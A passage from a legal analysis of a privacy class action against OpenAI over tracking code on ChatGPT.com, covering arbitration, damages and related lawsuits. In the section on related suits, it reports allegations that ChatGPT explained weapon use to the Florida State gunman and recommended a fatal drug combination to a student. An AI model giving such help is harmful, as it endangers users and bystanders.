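OpenAI has some reasons to prefer court to arbitration. To compel arbitration, it would have to prove that Couture formed a contract, which its consent defence may not require. *Chabolla v. ClassPass*, the case about unclear sign-up screens, was a dispute over an arbitration clause. Class Action's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, a post on the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's blog, notes that companies agonise over clauses like this but rarely consider whether users have agreed to them in the first place.

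Arbitration can also be expensive for a company, because lawyers who cannot bring a class action sometimes file thousands of individual demands, and the company may owe fees on each. OpenAI's terms provide for similar claims to be handled in batches, which would reduce that cost but not remove it.

OpenAI may be giving up its right to arbitrate with Couture by asking Huff to rule first. The Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. Sundance* (2022) that a company can lose this right through its conduct in court, even if it did not harm the other side. The Ninth Circuit looks at whether the company knew about the right and intentionally acted inconsistently with it.

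In *Newirth v. Aegis Senior Communities* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that Aegis had waived its right to arbitration. Aegis had first asked a judge to dismiss a proposed class action on its merits, and sought arbitration only after that failed. OpenAI has asked twice for a ruling that would defeat all of Couture's claims. If it loses and then asks for arbitration, she would have a good argument that it is too late. Explicitly reserving the right to arbitrate in its motions would help OpenAI, though perhaps not enough.

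Microsoft was more careful when ChatGPT subscribers sued it over its cloud computing deal with OpenAI. It accused the subscribers of trying to dodge the arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms, according to *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit* (Riley, 2025). *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (Miller, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the company was asking the judge to dismiss the claims or, failing that, send them to arbitration. Asking for both made it harder to argue that Microsoft had abandoned arbitration.

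Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the judge denied Microsoft's request for arbitration in September but dismissed the antitrust claim. Microsoft was relying on a contract between the plaintiffs and another company, so the ruling is little guide to whether OpenAI could enforce its own arbitration clause.

OpenAI could still enforce the arbitration clause against other users even if it has lost the right to do so against Couture. Those users are not parties to the case before certification, so OpenAI has had no chance to send them to arbitration. In *O'Connor v. Uber Technologies* (2018), the Ninth Circuit reversed the certification of a class of drivers because many had agreed to arbitrate individually. Such agreements may be the biggest threat to a large ChatGPT class. But OpenAI cannot count on enforcing them, because the same court held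 in *Hill v. Xerox Business Services* (2023) that a company had lost its right to arbitrate even with unnamed class members.

### What the damages could come to

CIPA allows the greater of $5,000 per violation or three times the person's actual damages. Few ChatGPT users could prove that a leaked title cost them money, so most would seek the $5,000. Under ECPA, a judge can award statutory damages of $10,000 or $100 for each day of violation, whichever is greater, so the daily rate matters only after 100 days.

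Suppose that one million Californians each suffered one violation. That number is an assumption made for the arithmetic, not an estimate of the class.

| Statute | Amount per person | Total for one million people |
|---|---|---|
| CIPA, one violation | $5,000 | $5 billion |
| ECPA, up to 100 days | $10,000 | $10 billion |
| ECPA, 150 days | $15,000 | $15 billion |

The totals also depend on what counts as a violation. If each chat title counted as a separate violation, someone with 20 chats could claim $100,000 under CIPA. A judge might refuse to let people collect under both statutes for the same disclosure.

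The lawyers in the Flo case took the simpler approach and asked for $5,000 per class member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). One of them estimated that there could be 1.6 million claimants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025), which would make the total $8 billion. Donato indicated in September 2025 that he favoured their plan for calculating damages, but there is no known award against Meta since then.

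The settlements in that case were far smaller. Google agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million, and Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo App's $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod* (2026) puts the class at roughly 12 million people. That is less than $5 each before legal fees, although people who file a claim will get more if many others don't. Google faced the same CIPA claim as Meta on behalf of the same Californians, so it paid well under 1% of what it might have owed under the statute.

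Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the firms that represented the Flo users, puts the settlement total at $59.5 million, including a settlement with the analytics company Flurry. On 29 October 2026 the judge said he would give final approval to that sum. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports that he also cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5%.

Settlements fall far below the statutory totals because both sides want to avoid risk. The plaintiffs could lose class certification, the trial or an appeal and get nothing, and the company could face a ruinous judgment. A defendant may also be unable to pay the full amount.

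Judges can also limit an award. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury's findings about 1.85 million robocalls had led to $925 million in damages, at $500 a call. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether the total was so disproportionate that it violated the constitutional right to due process. Under ECPA, judges "may" award statutory damages, which several appeals courts have read as allowing them to award none.

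Couture's privacy count carries no fixed damages, so a jury would have to set the amount. In *Rodriguez v. Google*, a class action over app data that Google collected after people had turned off a tracking setting, jurors awarded about $425 million in September 2025. The class had about 98 million members, so the award came to little more than $4 each.

Courts occasionally order payments in the billions. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta in October 2026 to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about its data practices. But the state brought that case itself, so it did not need a certified class.

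### The order Couture wants

Couture also wants an injunction, a court order that would make OpenAI stop disclosing users' information. The court might certify a class for this even if it refused to certify one for damages, because Rule 23 does not require predominance for a class that seeks only an injunction. In 2022, Gonzalez Rogers certified a class for an injunction but not for damages in *Brown v. Google*, the private browsing case. Google later settled by agreeing to delete or alter billions of records, and the class received no money.

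ChatGPT.com no longer seems to have the trackers that collected chat titles, which makes an injunction harder to get. Couture would need to show a real threat that OpenAI will use them again or that some other harm will continue. Her lawyers argue that the injury is continuing because Meta and Google have not destroyed the data. But she has not sued those companies, so an order against OpenAI alone would not make them delete it.

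## The other suits OpenAI faced that week and the privacy suits that followed

Couture's was at least the third lawsuit against OpenAI in four days. On 10 May a widow sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and on 12 May the parents of a college student sued over his fatal overdose. Both suits blame ChatGPT's advice, so they have little in common with Couture's, which is about tracking code. Apart from Lim's nearly identical suit of 5 May, the suits most like hers came in September and October, when other users and several state governments challenged what OpenAI does with people's chats. No court appears to have joined or coordinated any of these cases with Couture's.

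| Plaintiff | What happened that week | Harm alleged | Legal theory | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandana Joshi | Sued on 10 May | A death in a shooting | Negligence and product liability | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
| Jon Woodard | Withdrawal reported on 11 May | Hackers took user data | Failure to protect data | Dropped, but he can sue again |
| Sam Nelson's parents | Sued on 12 May | A fatal overdose | Wrongful death | No known ruling |
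| Amargo Couture | Sued on 13 May | Disclosure of chat topics | Wiretapping and invasion of privacy | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hit With Class Action Lawsuit* called Couture's suit the second of the week, but that count omits the overdose case. OpenAI was also on trial at the time in Elon Musk's case against the company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, began testifying on 12 May, according to AI Law Wiki's *News May 12 2026* (2026). Musk was challenging OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business, an issue unrelated to users' privacy.

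### The Florida State University shooting

Joshi sued in federal court in the Northern District of Florida. Her husband, Tiru Chabba, worked for the university's food supplier and was one of two people who died in the shooting on 17 April 2025. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), her lawyers allege that the gunman, a student named Phoenix Ikner, uploaded photos of his weapons and that ChatGPT explained how to use them. News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026) reports a further allegation that the chatbot told him how many deaths it usually takes to make national news.

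Joshi accuses OpenAI of negligence and of selling a defective product without adequate warnings. Her lawyers argue that OpenAI could have used a safer design, in which ChatGPT detected the pattern across Ikner's chats and passed them to a person for review. She is also suing Ikner for battery.

OpenAI denied wrongdoing, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. In late September it asked the court to dismiss a suit over the FSU shooting, apparently Joshi's. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argued it could not have known about the plan and had no duty to warn anyone. Joshi replied in mid-October that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

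At least three other people have sued over the same shooting. Madison Askins, a bystander whom the gunman wounded, filed *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) in July. Elizabeth Mall filed *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* in the same court. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

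In October OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three FSU suits, probably these. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argued it is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product. If the court accepts the second argument, the product liability claims fail, but the plaintiffs could still try to prove negligence. No ruling on the FSU motions is known.

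### The overdose and the stolen analytics data

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died on 31 May 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco Superior Court. They allege that on the day of his overdose ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax, a prescription sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). They also accuse OpenAI of deliberately removing safety measures to keep people using the chatbot, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026). OpenAI's answer in court is not publicly known.

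Woodard's suit had more to do with privacy. Hackers had broken into Mixpanel, a company that supplied OpenAI with web analytics. Woodard, a California resident, filed a proposed class action against both companies in the Northern District of California, alleging that they had failed to protect users' data. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026), the breach mainly affected people who used OpenAI's API, the service that lets developers build the company's models into their own software. It also affected some ChatGPT users who had contacted the help centre or logged in to the API.

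When OpenAI announced the breach in November 2025, it told users that the hackers had entered Mixpanel's systems, not its own, and had not obtained any chats. It also stopped using Mixpanel. Woodard then dropped his suit without prejudice, so no judge decided whether OpenAI was responsible for Mixpanel's security.

Woodard and Couture both objected to what happened to analytics data, but OpenAI would need different defences against them. Consent would have been little use against Woodard, because a user who agrees to let an analytics company receive data has not agreed to let hackers steal it. Couture complains that the code sent data to its intended recipients. The breach also provides little evidence of what Google Analytics received on ChatGPT.com, because most of the stolen data came from a different service.

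### How Couture's case differs from the death suits

Joshi has plainly suffered an injury, but she has to show that OpenAI is responsible for a killing someone else carried out. Couture has trouble showing that the tracking harmed her, though she can connect it directly to OpenAI because the company chose what code to put on its website.

Under the wiretap laws, Couture also doesn't have to show that ChatGPT was defective or that OpenAI was careless. She does have to show that someone intercepted the contents of a message, which Joshi doesn't have to prove. If Couture wins, the statutes provide fixed sums even if she lost no money. Joshi is seeking compensation for her family's actual losses, such as her husband's earnings and companionship, along with punitive damages.

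OpenAI's consent defence would not apply to Joshi's suit, because her husband was a bystander and his family is not suing over anything he typed into ChatGPT. Nelson did use ChatGPT, and OpenAI might point to warnings in its terms, but his acceptance of a privacy policy would not be a defence to a claim about drug advice. In the FSU cases, OpenAI argues that the gunman is responsible for his own crime. It cannot use that argument against Couture, who does not accuse any user of wrongdoing.

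### Whether one case could affect another

A panel of federal judges can send cases from different districts to a single judge for the early stages if the cases share questions of fact. Couture's case and the FSU suits share a defendant but hardly any facts. Combining them would save little work, since the evidence would be browser traffic in Couture's case and Ikner's conversations in the FSU suits.

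California has already used a similar process for suits against OpenAI in its state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the suits brought by the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, which also represents Nelson's parents, are now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. The group filed four more on 14 October and expects them to join. Couture's case cannot join because it is in federal court.

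OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause a family's federal suit claiming that ChatGPT provoked a murder-suicide, because there is a related case in state court. Seeborg refused because he thought OpenAI had treated a flexible guideline as a command, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If the overlap between those two cases was not enough, OpenAI would have even less reason to ask Huff to wait for a case about a shooting.

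A Florida ruling would not bind Huff, and most of the issues there don't arise in her case. Whether ChatGPT is a product, for example, is irrelevant to a wiretap claim. Joshi's lawyers expect OpenAI to invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, but argue that it doesn't apply because OpenAI itself creates ChatGPT's answers. Whatever the Florida court decides, Section 230 expressly leaves ECPA and similar state laws unaffected, so it should not give OpenAI a defence to Couture's wiretap claims.

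The free speech argument is slightly more likely to matter. If OpenAI persuades a court that ChatGPT's answers are speech, Couture could argue that a chat title is also speech ChatGPT communicated to her, and therefore the contents of a message. But this would be a supporting point at most, because wiretap law has its own definition of contents.

### The people who read chats

In September two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI misled them about how private those conversations are, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

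This suit is probably the closest of the later ones to Couture's. In both, adults complain that OpenAI let outsiders see something they had typed in private, and both depend on what OpenAI told the plaintiffs beforehand. The material in the September suit is more revealing, because a reviewer could read a whole conversation, while the trackers seem to have received only its title. But the September plaintiffs may face the same gap in their evidence as Couture, since OpenAI could ask how they know that anyone read their own chats.

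OpenAI's consent defence looks stronger against them. A company that reviews chats on OpenAI's instructions is the kind of supplier described in OpenAI's privacy policy, and OpenAI has told users on its help pages that outside contractors may see their content. Couture's better argument is that Meta and Google used the data for themselves, so a judge could rule for OpenAI in the September case without weakening hers. But if the judge found the supplier clause too vague to cover human reviewers, OpenAI would have more trouble using it to justify advertising trackers.

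The FSU plaintiffs and the September plaintiffs want nearly opposite things from OpenAI. Joshi and Askins blame the company for not having a person review the gunman's chats, while the September plaintiffs object that too many people see chats already. OpenAI could reasonably answer that checking for threats is different from reviewing ordinary conversations, but it would have to explain to users how it separates the two.

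OpenAI partly did so in August 2025, in a statement that Askins's lawyers quote in *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation*. It said that a small team reviews the chats of users who seem to be planning to hurt others, and may contact the police. The company said it was not reporting self-harm cases to them because of the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

That phrase could help Couture. She needs evidence that OpenAI encouraged people to think of their chats as private before its April 2026 email, and this statement came out eight months earlier. The evidence is imperfect because OpenAI also told users in the statement that people sometimes read their chats. But a user could accept that a safety team might read a threatening message and still not expect Meta to receive the title of a chat about her health.

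### Children's data

On 13 October a mother and her two children filed *Doe v. OpenAI*, a proposed class action in the Northern District of California. They accuse OpenAI of taking "highly sensitive and valuable data" from millions of young users without valid consent and using it to train its models, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. Couture instead objects to OpenAI passing data to others.

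Consent is central to both cases, but the children have arguments that Couture lacks. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires a website to get a parent's permission before collecting personal information from a child it knows is under 13. Teenagers are too old for that protection, but California lets minors cancel many of the contracts they make. Parents cannot sue under COPPA, but they can sue under state law over the same conduct because the Ninth Circuit decided in *Jones v. Google* (2022) that COPPA does not block state claims consistent with it.

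The children's case could still affect Couture's if the judge there examines ChatGPT's sign-up screen, which the children's lawyers have already described. The court might find that the screen gave users inadequate notice of OpenAI's terms and reach a final judgment that depends on that finding. If Couture saw the same screen, she could then ask Huff to hold OpenAI to the finding. The US Supreme Court allowed this in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), where a company had already fought over an issue in one case and lost.

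If OpenAI won the children's case, it could not do the same to Couture, because she had no chance to argue her side there. Neither is likely to matter soon, because the children sued five months after Couture and a judge could decide their case on age alone, without ruling on what an adult would have understood.

A settlement could come sooner than a final judgment. Couture's class definition, as IBTimes UK quotes it, has no age limit, so a child who used ChatGPT.com might belong to both classes. However, the Ninth Circuit held in *Hesse v. Sprint* (2010) that a class settlement can release only claims based on the same facts as the case being settled. A settlement over training data would therefore probably not release the tracking claims.

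### The suits by state attorneys general

The day after the children sued, the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They coordinated the suits and used the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

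The states' main claim is that OpenAI told consumers ChatGPT was safe while knowing that it could reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage violence or suicide. The suits also include privacy claims. Bernard and Hendrix describe a second argument, that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. Montana is among the states that also sued under state privacy law. None of the eight appears to be suing over Meta's or Google's tracking code.

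OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, but that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Those features address the safety claims more than the data claims, since a parental control on what a child sees does not limit what OpenAI may do with the child's chats.

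Florida's Attorney General had sued first, on 1 June. In *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI collects information about people's health, finances and relationships, often because ChatGPT asks for it. This allegation is closer to Couture's argument, in her amended complaint, that OpenAI encourages people to confide in the chatbot. If Florida obtains internal documents about that strategy and they become public, her lawyers could use them to argue that users reasonably expected privacy.

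The order Florida seeks would do nothing for her, since she is an adult in San Diego. The state wants a court to stop OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice, parental consent and a way to opt out, and to make it collect less, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

Florida's lawyers deliberately brought no federal claims, which helped keep the case in state court. OpenAI moved it to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in September despite a dispute over the role of COPPA (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The eight states that sued in October could cite that ruling if OpenAI tries to move their cases to federal court. For now, courts in nine states are due to consider many of the same claims separately.

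The states also avoid some of Couture's difficulties. An attorney general does not need to certify a class, and OpenAI's arbitration clause binds users rather than the state. The states can argue directly that OpenAI deceived people. Couture has brought no deception claim, so she can use OpenAI's statements only to show what she expected or agreed to. If a state court found that OpenAI had misled adults about the privacy of their chats, Couture could cite that finding against the consent defence, though Huff would not have to follow it. Such a finding is unlikely because the states are focusing on safety and children.
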